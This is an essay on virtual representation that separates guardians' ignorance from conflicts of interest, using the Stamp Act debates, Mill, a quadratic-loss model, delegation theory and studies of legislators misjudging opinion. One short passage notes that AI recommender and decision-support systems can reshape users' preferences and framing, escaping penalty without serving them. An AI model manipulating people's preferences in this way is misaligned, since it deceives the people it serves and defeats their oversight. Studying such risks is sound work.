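# Knowledge failures and incentive failures in guarding other people's interests

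## Virtual representation and the two reasons it fails

Virtual representation is the claim that legislators represent people who had no vote in choosing them. The idea comes from eighteenth-century British politics, when most adults could not vote and defenders of Parliament held that its members still looked after everyone's interests. *The Avatars of virtual representation* (Parvu 2010) argues that the core of the concept is the missing electoral connection between the representative and the people he represents, and that political theorists have kept this core while dropping much of what the politician Edmund Burke first built around it. People also make this claim outside parliaments. When an official, a company or an AI system that predicts people's choices decides something for people who have no say in it, somebody will usually claim that their interests are protected. In this report,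 the guardian is whoever decides, and the represented are the people whose interests the guardian should protect.

The standard example is Parliament's Stamp Act of 22 March 1765, which taxed legal papers, official documents and publications in the American colonies. A colonist paid £4 for the stamp on a licence to sell wine, ten shillings for one on a grant of probate and a shilling for one on a pack of playing cards. Britain had won the Seven Years War (1756-63) at a cost that some estimates put as high as £70 million, according to History of Parliament's *'Very grievous and unconstitutional'* (2016), and it now had a large army to keep in North America. The colonists elected nobody to Parliament, and they protested, sometimes violently, that they owed no tax that their own representatives had not agreed to, as UK Parliament's *The Stamp Act and the American colonies 1763-67* recounts.

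### The case for Parliament

The government's supporters replied that the colonists were represented in the same way as most Britons. Thomas Whately made this case at length in his 1765 pamphlet *The Regulations Lately Made Concerning the Colonies*. According to Liberty Fund's *Thomas Whately and National Affection in Politics*, he was private secretary to the prime minister, George Grenville, and helped draft the Act. Whately granted that British subjects pay only taxes to which their representatives have consented, but he denied that a person needs a vote to have a representative. He pointed out that nine tenths of the people of Britain had no vote, because the right to vote was tied to particular kinds of property and to residence in particular places. His list of people without votes, printed in Teaching American History's *The Regulations Lately Made*, includes leaseholders, women, minors,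 the merchants of London, the East India Company and the inhabitants of Leeds, Halifax, Birmingham and Manchester. He argued that nobody said Parliament taxed these people without their consent, and that the colonists were in exactly the same position. Of British subjects, he wrote, "none are actually, all are virtually represented in Parliament".

This rested on Whately's view that each member of Parliament sat for the whole nation and failed in his duty if he sacrificed the general interest to his own borough. Otherwise Old Sarum, a borough with almost no inhabitants that still returned members, would enjoy liberties that Birmingham lacked. The National Humanities Center's *Parliamentary Debate on the Stamp Act, 9 February 1765* records Grenville telling the Commons that the colonists' objection "goes to all laws in general". If Parliament could not tax Americans without American members,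 he argued, it could not regulate their trade either, and they had put up with its trade laws for a century.

Whately's argument is better than its reputation suggests. Anyone who rejects virtual representation for Boston but not for Birmingham has to explain how the two towns differ, or else accept that most of Britain had no representation. But Whately gave a reason why members *ought* to attend to people who could not vote for them, and very little reason to expect that they would. Members could feel that duty without knowing what a Virginian could afford to pay, and they lost nothing by neglecting it.

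### Ignorance and conflicting interest

Those two gaps correspond to two ways a guardian can harm the people he represents. In a knowledge failure, he harms them because he does not know, or misreads, what they want or need. In an incentive failure, he harms them because his interests conflict with theirs and he faces no sanction for acting on his own. A sanction is a penalty that the represented, or someone acting for them, can impose on a guardian who serves them badly, such as removal from office.

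One way to tell a knowledge failure from an incentive failure is to ask what would happen if the guardian received a full and accurate account of the people he represents and nothing else changed. If his decision would improve, the cause was ignorance, and if he would do the same thing again, the cause is what he gains from it. An incentive failure requires both a conflict of interest and the lack of a sanction. A guardian whose interests align with those of the people he represents may do them no harm even if they can never punish him, and a guardian with every reason to exploit them may behave decently because he wants to keep his post.

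The colonists complained of both failures, sometimes in a single sentence. On 30 May 1765 the House of Burgesses, the elected chamber of Virginia's legislature, adopted four of the resolutions Patrick Henry had proposed against the Stamp Act. In the third, the burgesses argued that the only security against burdensome taxes is for the people to tax themselves or choose the persons who tax them, and they gave two reasons. Chosen representatives "can only know what Taxes the People are able to bear" (meaning that they alone can know it), or the easiest way of raising them, and such representatives "must themselves be affected by every Tax laid on the People". The wording is from Liberty Fund's *Resolutions of the Stamp Act Congress*, which prints the Virginia text beside the Congress's later declarations.

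The burgesses joined knowledge and incentive with an "and". Colonial Williamsburg's *Patrick Henry's Resolutions* gives a second version of the resolve, in which the representatives are "equally affected" by the taxes. A rich planter who votes for a duty on cheap playing cards is affected by it if he ever buys a pack, but he is hardly affected as much as a labourer who plays every week. The House adopted the weaker wording, which requires only that representatives be affected, and an elected assembly of wealthy men could meet that requirement without much trouble.

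The Stamp Act is a test case for the burgesses' point about knowledge. The colonists had to buy the stamps in British currency, not colonial money. The Stamp Act Congress, a meeting of delegates from several colonies in October 1765, declared that the scarcity of specie (coin) made payment "absolutely impracticable". Whately had foreseen part of this problem, but he thought Parliament would avoid draining the colonies of cash if it spent the revenue on troops stationed there. He also admitted that the colonies' ability to pay was "not yet sufficiently known", and recommended the tax anyway.

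That looks like a knowledge failure, though the Congress's word does not prove it. Its delegates did not want to pay, so they had a reason to call the tax impossible. Whately suspected them of exaggerating, and wrote that British taxpayers would be hard to persuade that the colonists could afford as little as they pretended. A guardian always faces this difficulty when the people he guards have no elected spokesmen. He hears mostly complaints from interested parties, so he discounts them, sometimes rightly. An American member of the Commons would also have been an interested party, but ministers could have questioned him in debate and might have needed his vote.

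Benjamin Franklin had separated the same two complaints more than ten years earlier, in letters of December 1754 to William Shirley, the governor of Massachusetts. In the letter reprinted in History Carper's *No Taxation Without Representation*, he wrote that the colonists would suffer first from any invasion and were therefore likely to be better judges of how many soldiers and forts they needed, and of what they could pay, than a Parliament "at so great a Distance". In the same letter, reprinted in Italian as *Lettera a William Shirley*, he observed that many of the governors Britain sent out came only to make a fortune and take it home, owned no land in the colonies, and might like to keep up more troops than necessary because of the profits. Even an honest Parliament would misjudge the number of regiments from across an ocean, while a governor who profited from spare regiments would raise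 them even if he knew the right number.

The letters were used again during the crisis. Houston's edition, *To Governor Shirley* (2012), prints them with a preface to the printer of the *London Chronicle* dated 8 February 1766, less than six weeks before Parliament repealed the Act.

### When the guardian pays too

Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, was one of the sharpest critics of virtual representation, but he thought it worked perfectly well in England, even though it seems hopeless if both complaints are sound. In *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies*, also published in 1765, he called the doctrine, as ministers applied it to America, a cobweb "spread to catch the unwary". He complained that its advocates had never defined it, and he gave a definition that supplied the difference between Birmingham and Boston needed to answer Whately.

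Dulany argued that nothing about a leaseholder, a London merchant or an inhabitant of Manchester bars him personally from voting, since he can acquire the qualifying property. Many people in each group already vote, some sit in Parliament, and they are neighbours, friends and relations of those who do not. Any tax that oppresses the voteless merchant therefore also falls on the voting merchant and the member: "The one can't be injured, and the other indemnified." And if Parliament did not tax the non-voters, nobody would, and they would enjoy what taxes buy without paying. Under those conditions, Dulany thought it was reasonable to treat the electors as standing in for the non-electors and the members as representing both.

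Under this shared-burden test, virtual representation is tolerable where the guardian, and the people who can remove him, bear whatever he imposes on the represented. The test is attractive because a member of Parliament does not have to be generous or study Halifax. He pays the same taxes as the Halifax clothier, so he protects the clothier by looking after his own money. Whately had relied on the member's sense of duty instead. Sharing the burden also makes the member less ignorant, because he learns what a tax costs by paying it.

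The colonies failed the test on every count. Voting in British elections required being there in person, so a colonist with enough land to qualify would have had to stop living in America to use his vote. Colonial assemblies already taxed their own people, so exemption from Parliament's taxes did not leave colonists untaxed. A tax on Americans could also be imposed without affecting any English voters. Dulany warned that measures harsh to the colonies "might become popular in England" if the English expected their own burdens to lighten as a result. Members of Parliament would then risk losing their seats for being too kind to Americans, so English voters' power to remove them would make harm to the colonies more likely.

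He wrote that this "might" happen, but something close to it already had. According to History of Parliament, Grenville turned to the colonies for revenue largely because the Cider Tax of 1763 had proved so unpopular at home. The colonists' anger, unlike that of English drinkers, could not lose a member his seat. That evidence isn't enough to call the whole Act an incentive failure. The debt was real, the troops were in America, and Whately's claim that the people they protected should contribute was a respectable one. But these reasons explain why Parliament wanted money from somewhere better than they explain why it chose the colonists at that moment.

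Dulany also found a precedent for asking who bears a burden before asking who may consent to it. Under Edward III in the fourteenth century, the Crown wanted help with Ireland's troubled affairs from the English lords who held land there. It sent writs to those lords and also to women who owned Irish land, telling the women to send deputies to Westminster to confer and consent. These women would have had only virtual representatives for a general tax, but because this charge fell on them separately from everybody else, the Crown wanted their own agents to represent them.

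He conceded that Britain and the colonies had allied interests, so that an injury to America would eventually hurt the mother country. This did not protect the colonists because the harm would come back slowly and indirectly, through a chain of reasoning that few English voters would bother to follow, while the hope of lower taxes was immediate. A shared interest restrains a guardian only if he, or those he answers to, can see it. Here a knowledge failure contributed to an incentive failure. Incentives can also cause ignorance, since guardians who gain from a policy may find it convenient not to understand what it does.

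Colonists soon boycotted British goods, which damaged British trade, and Parliament repealed the Act on 18 March 1766. The boycotts may have taught the British what Dulany's roundabout route looked like, or they may simply have made the policy expensive. The record does not settle which mattered more. As UK Parliament notes, Franklin also answered 174 questions over four hours before a Commons committee that winter, so Parliament received information and came under pressure at the same time. On the day of the repeal, it also passed the Declaratory Act, which asserted its right to legislate for the colonies in all cases whatsoever, so members had changed their minds about the tax without conceding anything on who should decide.

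The shared-burden test fits some English non-voters poorly, a weakness Dulany had no reason to dwell on. The non-voters he discussed were mostly people of some wealth, such as leaseholders, merchants and holders of government debt. Whately's list had also included women and minors, who could not become electors however much land they held, and whom Dulany's chain of connections reaches only through their families. More seriously, the test suits a tax that falls on a whole trade or town, voters included, but many laws move money or power from one group at home to another. A statute that holds down wages hurts the labourer and helps his employer, and if only the employer votes, the labourer is in the same position as the colonist.

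### A Parliament that means well

John Stuart Mill argued in the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a person's interests are secure only when that person is able, and disposed, to stand up for them. Each person, he wrote, is "the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests". Mill knew that this sounded like a doctrine of universal selfishness, but his argument did not depend on one. Even if a ruling class does not knowingly sacrifice the others, the interests of the excluded, without their natural defenders, are always in danger of being overlooked and, when anyone does look at them, are "seen with very different eyes".

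Mill's evidence was how Britain's rulers had treated the working class, which he regarded as having no direct part in government. He argued that the ruling classes had once meant to sacrifice the workers' interests to their own, citing their long, persistent attempts to keep down wages by law. This was a clear case of incentive failure, since legislators surely knew that labourers wanted higher wages. By 1861, he thought, the ruling classes had the opposite intention. They willingly gave up money to benefit the poor, and if they erred, it was by being too generous. He doubted that any rulers in history had been more sincere in wanting to do their duty by poorer people.

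But Mill asked whether Parliament ever for an instant looked at any question "with the eyes of a working man." He suspected that every leading member of both Houses thought the masters wholly right about strikes and the men's view simply absurd. People who had studied the question knew better, he wrote, and Parliament would have had to argue it far less superficially if the strikers had been able to make themselves heard there. He thought working men were sometimes quite as near the truth as their employers, though he did not claim they were generally nearer. In any case, he thought, members owed them a respectful hearing.

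The passage is valuable because workers remain excluded while intentions toward them change from hostility to goodwill, and they still lose out, though in a different way. If Mill's description is right, incentive failure cannot fully explain their losses, because the incentive to harm them had largely gone.

Mill was well placed to observe Parliament, but he was arguing for wider participation in government, and he counted no votes or speeches. His strike example is also a less clear case of ignorance than it first appears. Many of the men who found strikes absurd were employers or lived among them, and a strike threatens an employer's control in a way that a donation does not. Someone can give generously to charity and still be unable to see the point of a union, and his position probably has something to do with that. Parliament's generosity does rule out a simple wish to keep workers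 poor, but it does not rule out a subtler motive. I think the case for a separate knowledge failure survives, since the members Mill described were sincere and a sincere man can at least be taught, but the boundary between the two failures is blurrier than his contrast between the two periods implies.

In his sixth chapter Mill divided the dangers of representative government into two kinds. The first is "general ignorance and incapacity" in the controlling body, which he immediately softened to insufficient mental qualifications. The second is the influence of "interests not identical with the general welfare of the community", which he called "sinister interests", a phrase borrowed from Jeremy Bentham. The first danger is not quite a knowledge failure, because Mill had in mind legislators and voters who lack intelligence or education. The members who misjudged strikes were among the best-educated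 people in the country, but even a brilliant assembly can know next to nothing about the people it governs.

Mill was more blunt about sinister interests. He argued that kings gain from heavy taxes and from silencing criticism, and will pursue both unless fear of resistance deters them. He saw the same danger in majorities, and asked whether a white majority would allow equal justice to a black minority, or an English majority to an Irish one. Rulers act on what they believe their interests to be, and holding power makes those interests seem more important to them.

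Mill proposed a separate remedy for each danger. Against incapacity, he wanted trained officials to do the skilled work of government while a representative body watched and controlled them. Against sinister interest, he wanted labourers and employers each to command about half the votes in Parliament, so that the fair-minded minority on either side could tip the result. Neither remedy solves the other problem. He credited the aristocracies of Rome and Venice with great political skill, but observed that they used it for the glory of the state, often at the expense of their citizens' happiness. More skill would only have helped them pursue that glory more effectively. The Parliament of 1861 had the opposite problem. Its members already meant well, so an appeal to their conscience would have achieved nothing.

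The same goes for the Stamp Act. An accurate report on the supply of coin in Virginia might have changed the currency in which colonists paid, but English voters would still have disliked the Cider Tax. Mill concluded that "no intention, however sincere, of protecting the interests of others" makes it safe to tie their hands. He preferred to give the people concerned a share in power. This addresses both failures, because a member elected by working men can tell the House what a strike is about and can also vote on their behalf. Giving people a better-informed guardian but no vote addresses only the knowledge failure, so something else must give the guardian an incentive to protect their interests.

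## A model that separates ignorance from conflicting interest

Mill treated ignorance and sinister interest as separate dangers with separate remedies. A small model combines both in one formula, which can be used to calculate how much harm each does and how much of that harm a remedy removes.

Suppose a guardian has to choose one number, x, such as a yearly tax in shillings a head. The represented want t, the tax they would choose if they knew everything relevant. The model measures their loss as the square of the gap, (x − t)², so a tax four shillings too high or too low hurts them four times as much as one that is off by two.

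The guardian has to estimate t. His estimates are right on average, with a variance (the average squared error) of s². If s² is 4, a typical estimate is off by about two shillings. He also has his own interests, so even if he knew t, he would rather set the tax at t + b. In Dulany's account of colonial taxation, b is the extra money that English voters would like Americans to pay so that the voters can pay less.

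The sanction is a penalty that grows with the distance between the policy and t, with a weight of k. Elections are one source of k. Members of Parliament had little to fear from the colonists, so for them k was close to zero. The guardian chooses x to minimise the expected value of

(x − t − b)² + k(x − t)²

His own interest pulls him towards t + b and the penalty pulls him back towards t. Since he cannot see t, he has to work from his best estimate, m. His uncertainty adds (1 + k)s² to his expected cost whatever he does, so it does not change his choice. At the best x, the two pulls balance:

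(x − m − b) + k(x − m) = 0, which gives x = m + b/(1 + k)

So he takes his best estimate of what people want and adds a share of what he wants. With no sanction he adds all of b, with k = 1 half of it, and with k = 3 a quarter.

The gap between the policy and t is then his estimation error plus b/(1 + k). Squaring this sum gives the error squared, the square of b/(1 + k), and a cross term that multiplies the two together. The cross term averages out to zero because the guardian overestimates t as much as he underestimates it. The expected loss to the represented is

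s² + (b/(1 + k))²

The s² term is the knowledge failure and the rest is the incentive failure. The latter disappears if b is zero and shrinks toward zero as k grows.

### What each remedy removes

The table gives the loss for a guardian with a serious conflict of interest (b = 2) and one with a mild conflict (b = 0.5).

| Guardian | s² | b | k | Loss from ignorance | Loss from conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
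| Ignorant, no sanction | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Fully informed, no sanction | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ignorant, with sanction | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Fully informed, with sanction | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignorant, no sanction, mild conflict | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Fully informed, no sanction, mild conflict | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the conflict is serious, perfect knowledge halves the loss to 4, all of it due to the guardian's interests. When the conflict is mild, perfect knowledge removes about 94% of the loss, and a sanction would hardly be worth setting up. People who hope to fix a bad guardian with better information and people who think information is beside the point could both be right, but about different guardians. If Mill was right about the ruling classes of 1861, they were close to the bottom rows of the table. Grenville's Parliament, which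 wanted money from people who could not vote against it, was probably closer to the top.

Full information saves 4 with or without a sanction, and the sanction saves 3 whether or not the guardian is well informed. Further increases in k save less and less, and raising it from 1 to 3 saves only another 0.75.

The formula also suggests how to tell the two failures apart in a guardian's record. Ignorance scatters his decisions on both sides of what people wanted, while conflicting interest shifts them all the same way. Over many decisions, the average miss approaches b/(1 + k) and the spread around it approaches s. A single decision is weak evidence of either failure. With s² = 4, b = 2, no sanction and errors that follow a bell curve, about one decision in six would come out lower than the represented wanted, even though the guardian always wants it higher.

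This method fails when a whole class of guardians misreads people in the same direction, as Mill thought Parliament misread strikers. A shared mistake produces the same one-sided record as a shared interest, and we could tell the two apart only by giving the guardians better information.

### When it pays to leave the decision to someone else

The represented can also make mistakes when they decide for themselves. People may know that they want a safe frontier at a bearable cost and still misjudge how many regiments that takes. Call the variance of their own error v. They have no conflict of interest with themselves, so v is their whole loss, and they do better with the guardian only if

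(b/(1 + k))² < v − s²

The right-hand side is the guardian's advantage in knowledge, and the conflict that remains after the sanction has to be smaller than that advantage. If the guardian knows less than the people represented, the right-hand side is negative, and no amount of goodwill or punishment can make up for it. Franklin made this kind of argument when he claimed that the colonists were likely to be better judges of their own forts. It would have held even if Parliament had no conflict of interest with the colonists.

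Suppose v is 3. A guardian with b = 2 who knows t exactly and faces no sanction causes the represented a loss of 4, so they do better deciding for themselves. He becomes the better choice if b falls below about 1.73 or k rises above about 0.15, which is a weak sanction. The ignorant guardian with s² = 4 remains the worse choice at any k. The sanction in this model is unusually good because it punishes distance from the true t. In practice, people who misjudge their own interests might punish a guardian who had served them well.

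Parliament never offered the colonists this choice, but the condition still determines whether they would have had good reason to leave the decision to Parliament.

The answer can also differ from one subject to another. Parliament might have been well informed and nearly disinterested about naval defence but neither about taxes. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study this difference for AI systems in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They prove that a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if learning exactly what the guardian believes and values would bring her round to his ranking of the options. Handing over one kind of decision can be reasonable with much less agreement, provided the guardian is accurate enough. Their theorem assumes people who maximise expected utility and update their beliefs perfectly, which nobody does, but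 relaxing these assumptions would hardly make it safer to give a guardian power over every decision, which is what Parliament claimed in the Declaratory Act.

### What delegation theory proves

Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s under the name "delegation". In their terms, the principal is the person whose interests are at stake (the represented), and the agent is the better-informed person who decides for her (the guardian).

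Bengt Holmström, in his 1978 thesis and a 1984 essay, studied how people can limit a guardian's options when they cannot pay him according to results. In his model, they choose a set of permitted decisions, and the guardian, who alone knows the true state of affairs, picks one. According to Hajiaghayi and Shin's *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), Holmström found conditions under which the best set is a single unbroken range, and showed that the guardian should get more discretion the closer his preferences are to those of the people he represents. Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation* (2008) later gave more general conditions and showed that a single range is best whenever preferences are sufficiently aligned.

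A limit on the guardian's choices is a third instrument, alongside information and sanctions. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann 2009) sets out the standard example, which keeps the squared losses and constant bias b but lets t fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Since the guardian always wants to go higher than the represented would like, the represented need only impose a cap. He chooses freely below the cap and stops at it when he would like to exceed it. The best cap is 1 − b as long as b is below one half. A colonial charter that limited the rate of any tax Parliament could impose would have worked this way, without requiring anyone to know the right rate in a given year.

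The people represented could also keep the decision and ask the guardian for advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved that they should instead hand control to the better-informed guardian, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to their own uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that a biased adviser distorts his reports an order of magnitude more than he would distort the decision.

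In the standard example with b = 0.1, the guardian would like to exaggerate t. The represented know this and discount what he tells them, so he exaggerates more, and precise reports become worthless. The most he can credibly tell them is whether t is above or below 0.3, after which they choose 0.65 or 0.15. If t is exactly 0.3, he would like them to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to misreport. The represented avoid a bias of only 0.1 but lose much of his knowledge.

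Worked through for three sizes of conflict, the expected losses of the represented are:

| Conflict b | Decide alone | Hear advice, then decide | Hand over fully | Hand over with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

When b is 0.25 or higher, advice carries no information. Handing over the decision fully is still better than deciding alone at b = 0.25, but at 0.4 it does almost twice as much harm as deciding alone. Even the best cap is only slightly better than having no guardian at 0.4.

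Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the guardian's decision usually leaves the people represented worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because people who cannot see t have to veto on suspicion, and a guardian who expects this will propose what they will accept instead of what best fits the facts.

These results depend on the represented knowing how large b is. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that Dessein's ranking can go either way when the conflict depends on something only the guardian can see. They tested such a case in the laboratory. A manager and a worker had to choose one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid her 120 and the worker 10, the worker's favourite reversed those payoffs, and a compromise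 paid each 80. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of conflict is below 30%, forbid the worker's favourite if it is between 30% and about 48%, and allow only her own favourite above that.

Managers who delegated restricted workers more when conflict was more likely, as theory predicts. But the researchers found no significant steady relationship between the likelihood of conflict and whether managers delegated at all. Workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and mostly distorted it when interests clashed, so their advice was more informative than the simplest equilibrium predictions allow. This was one experiment with made-up projects, and interests conflicted only some of the time, whereas in Dessein's model they always do. Still, it suggests that keeping the decision and listening to an expert with a stake in the outcome works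 better in practice than the table implies.

### Where the assumptions give way

Squaring the losses is probably not the most dangerous choice, though it looks the most arbitrary. It builds in risk aversion, but Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that surprisingly few results in the political literature depend on that assumption.

The model also has one dimension, and real policies have many. If losses in different dimensions add, the formula applies to each one and the results can be summed. But sanctions do not reach every dimension equally. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support that draws on Dessein, qualities such as prudence and fairness are hard to measure and to write into a contract, so a guardian may face a large k on cost and almost none on caution. The model also assumes that the represented and the guardian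 choose from the same options. Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which it is worth handing the decision to someone with identical beliefs and values only because he can reach better options, even if he charges a fee.

The assumption that t is stable is harder to defend. The penalty depends on the gap between x and t, and a guardian can close that gap by changing t. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxing people who delegate to AI agents, notes, citing earlier work, that the incentives behind recommender systems can change what their users prefer. *Behavioural feasible set* makes a related point about an AI system that chooses which options people see and how to frame them. A guardian that changes t in this way could incur no penalty under the formula without having served anyone's interests. The assumption is safe enough for the stamp duty, because the colonists continued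 to dislike it.

The evidence most undermines the assumption that knowledge is independent of interest, because s² changes with the guardian's incentives. Aghion and Tirole argue in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that who holds the right to decide affects who becomes informed, and that giving an agent more effective control encourages his initiative but reduces the principal's control. Even in the simple model, the guardian's loss from ignorance is (1 + k)s², so a sanction of k = 1 doubles what he gains from finding out what people want. The losses from ignorance and conflicting interest are therefore linked, and a better-informed guardian does not necessarily serve people better. Anesi and Seidmann show that, for every intermediate size of conflict, the represented can do better with some amateur who cannot tell certain situations apart than with an expert who has the same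 bias.

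## How guardians learn what people want, and how often they are wrong

The single number s² combines several kinds of ignorance a guardian can have. Whately, who admitted that nobody yet knew enough about what the colonies could pay, lacked facts about people's circumstances, such as what they earned and how much coin they held. A guardian with all those facts could still be ignorant of people's stated preferences, meaning what they would answer if asked. A guardian who had polled them on every current question could still miss interests they had not yet put into words because the matter had never come up.

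*Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) calls interests "uncrystallized" when the issue has not been on the political agenda for long, candidates have taken no public position on it and parties have not organised around it. A tax office can gather facts about people's circumstances without talking to anyone, and a pollster can collect stated preferences by asking. Asking works badly for uncrystallized interests, because the guardian does not know what to ask and the people he asks may have no answer ready.

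### Interests nobody has voiced

Mansbridge's clearest example comes from the US Senate in 1993. Senator Jesse Helms tried to renew the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that included the Confederate flag by adding an amendment to an unrelated bill. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator at the time, argued vehemently against the amendment and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes to defeat it. She had almost certainly never mentioned the patent in her Illinois campaign. She had no reason to fear that voters would punish her for staying quiet, since without her the amendment would have passed unnoticed. Mansbridge concludes that Moseley-Braun acted mainly because her own experience led her to notice the flag and be offended by it.

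The other senators changed their votes after hearing what the flag meant to Black Americans, which suggests they hadn't understood this before. But the speech also drew attention to a vote that would otherwise have had no consequences for them, so some may have been responding to the publicity.

Mansbridge argues that elections can represent uncrystallized interests, which voters have not expressed, because voters choose somebody whose life resembles theirs and expect him to react to a new question roughly as they would. In 1981 she asked members of the Illinois legislature how they knew what their constituents thought of the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of equal rights for women in the US Constitution. One rural member, who had not needed to consult his constituents, said they felt as he did because "they were brought up the same way that I am". Shared experience helps explain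 the Virginia burgesses' claim that only chosen representatives can know what taxes people are able to bear, but it also shows the claim's limit, since a wealthy planter had not lived like most Virginians.

Sharing people's background does not guarantee that a representative will act for them. Mansbridge reports that in the 1970s the political scientist Irene Diamond studied New Hampshire, the state with the most women in its legislature, and found that most of these legislators did not see themselves as acting for women. Many were older homemakers who did not want a political career, and the job paid $200 a year. Any one shared characteristic is also a crude guide to what people want. The Illinois Commission on the Status of Women proposed a bill that made rape in marriage a crime and required the accused to show that the victim had consented. Only one of the commission's 16 members was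 a Black woman. Mansbridge could not establish whether the commission had discussed what the change meant for Black women, who had to weigh it against the history of lynching and the unequal conviction rates of Black and white men.

She therefore recommends this kind of representation only in certain contexts, and Mansbridge's *Contingent Yes Revisited* adds that who makes the best representative also depends on context. Her evidence consists of cases, because a researcher cannot check a guardian's guesses against opinions that nobody has formed.

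A deeper difficulty is that some interests may not exist until people discuss them. Moseley-Braun's constituents would have objected to the flag at once, so a well-informed outsider could in principle have predicted their reaction. In other cases people work out what they want by arguing about it, and Mansbridge says that deliberation aims partly at transforming interests. If people can form such interests only by taking part in the discussion, even a perfectly informed guardian could not stand in for them.

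### What each channel carries

Apart from selecting people with particular backgrounds, elections give the winners little information about voters. Each candidate holds positions on dozens of issues, so a winner learns that voters preferred him but not which of his positions they liked. He also learns nothing directly about their incomes or debts.

Petitions and protests show what people say they want and how strongly they want it. They also provide facts about people's circumstances, though usually from interested parties, as when the Stamp Act Congress told Parliament that the colonies were short of coin. Drafting a petition can put an interest into words for the first time. But the guardian hears only from people who organise. In 2009 a group affiliated with the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, circulated a memo on how to "pack the hall" at a politician's public meeting, and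 advised similar groups to make their representatives feel that a majority opposed President Obama's programme. Broockman and Skovron (2018) describe the episode in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, the largest study of how well American politicians know their constituents.

Surveys reach people who never write to anyone, and they can collect facts about people's circumstances as well as their preferences. But a survey can include only questions that somebody has thought of, and few surveys are large enough to describe a single district. Broockman and Skovron measured public opinion with the 2014 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, which had 56,200 American respondents, fewer than eight for each of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. To estimate opinion in each district, they statistically modeled how answers vary with age, race, education, gender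 and place, then weighted the model's predictions by the number of people of each type living there. AI systems that predict preferences extend this approach much further.

Personal contact can give a guardian all three kinds of knowledge. Someone who asks a councillor for help with a problem at home tells him about her circumstances, and may raise something he has never thought about. But contact depends on trust. Mansbridge cites Claudine Gay's finding that Black constituents were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the comparison for women and found no such difference.

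Staff pass on what arrives through the other channels, so they can lose or distort any of it. In 1970 Senator Birch Bayh, arguably the Equal Rights Amendment's strongest supporter among progressive senators, suggested wording based on the Fourteenth Amendment's existing guarantee of equal rights by race. The amendment's activists distrusted him, and more so after the young man he had assigned to the project reportedly called them "hysterical". They rejected the wording as too weak. Mansbridge thinks it would have cleared up an uncertainty that later helped to defeat the amendment in the states, and that a woman senator might have persuaded the activists to accept it. Her account relies on a long chain of hypothetical events, but Bayh and the activists did fail to understand each other even though they wanted much the same thing.

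### Measuring the errors

Broockman and Skovron asked candidates for state legislatures, including sitting members, "What percent of the people living in your district would agree" with a series of policies. The 3,765 surveys they collected in 2012 and 2014 contained 11,803 estimates. For 2014, they compared the estimates with answers from residents of the same districts to almost identically worded questions.

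| Policy | Actual support in the average district (%) | Politicians' average estimate (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84.3 | 48.5 | −35.8 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57.5 | 39.0 | −18.5 |
| Abortion always legal as a matter of choice | 55.3 | 46.0 | −9.3 |
| Legal status for working illegal immigrants | 45.9 | 37.2 | −8.7 |
| Same-sex marriage | 56.6 | 49.6 | −7.0 |
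| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 43.6 | 47.1 | +3.6 |
| Police may question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38.2 | 50.1 | +12.0 |

On all seven issues, politicians thought their districts were more conservative than they were. Republicans accounted for most of the error, but Democrats also overestimated their districts' conservatism, which is hard to explain as wishful thinking. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed their constituents opposed it by three to one.

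The politicians' estimates rose and fell with real opinion from district to district, but were shifted too far to the right. The error persisted among sitting legislators, among candidates in very close races and when Broockman and Skovron counted only the opinions of people who voted. These guardians have an unusually strong reason to know what people want. In 2019, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that senior staff in the US Congress also misjudged the opinions of the people their members represented.

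Shared errors do more damage than scattered ones. Political scientists had argued that individual legislators' mistakes would cancel out across a legislature. If a hundred legislators each misjudged public opinion by about 18 points, at random and independently, the average of their estimates would typically be off by less than 2 points. If they all erred in the same direction, the average would be off by 18 points however many legislators there were. One-sided decisions could then result from either ignorance or self-interest, and we couldn't tell which from the decisions alone. Broockman and Skovron avoided this problem by asking politicians what they believed instead of inferring it from their votes.

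Some of the error may come from the difficulty of putting a percentage on public opinion. The politicians' average estimates all fall between 37% and 50%, while actual support ranges from 38% to 84%, so the large error on background checks may partly reflect a habit of guessing near the middle. But that habit cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would have pushed estimates of support for legalising immigrants above the actual 46%, towards 50%, whereas politicians put it at 37%.

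More recent work gives further reason to think that the standard question exaggerates the problem. In *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians to place their average constituent on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. The politicians placed this constituent 0.67 points too far to the right, a larger gap than the one between Canadian men and women. They also distributed twenty tokens along the scale, each representing 5% of residents. The average of these distributions was only 0.19 points too far to the right.

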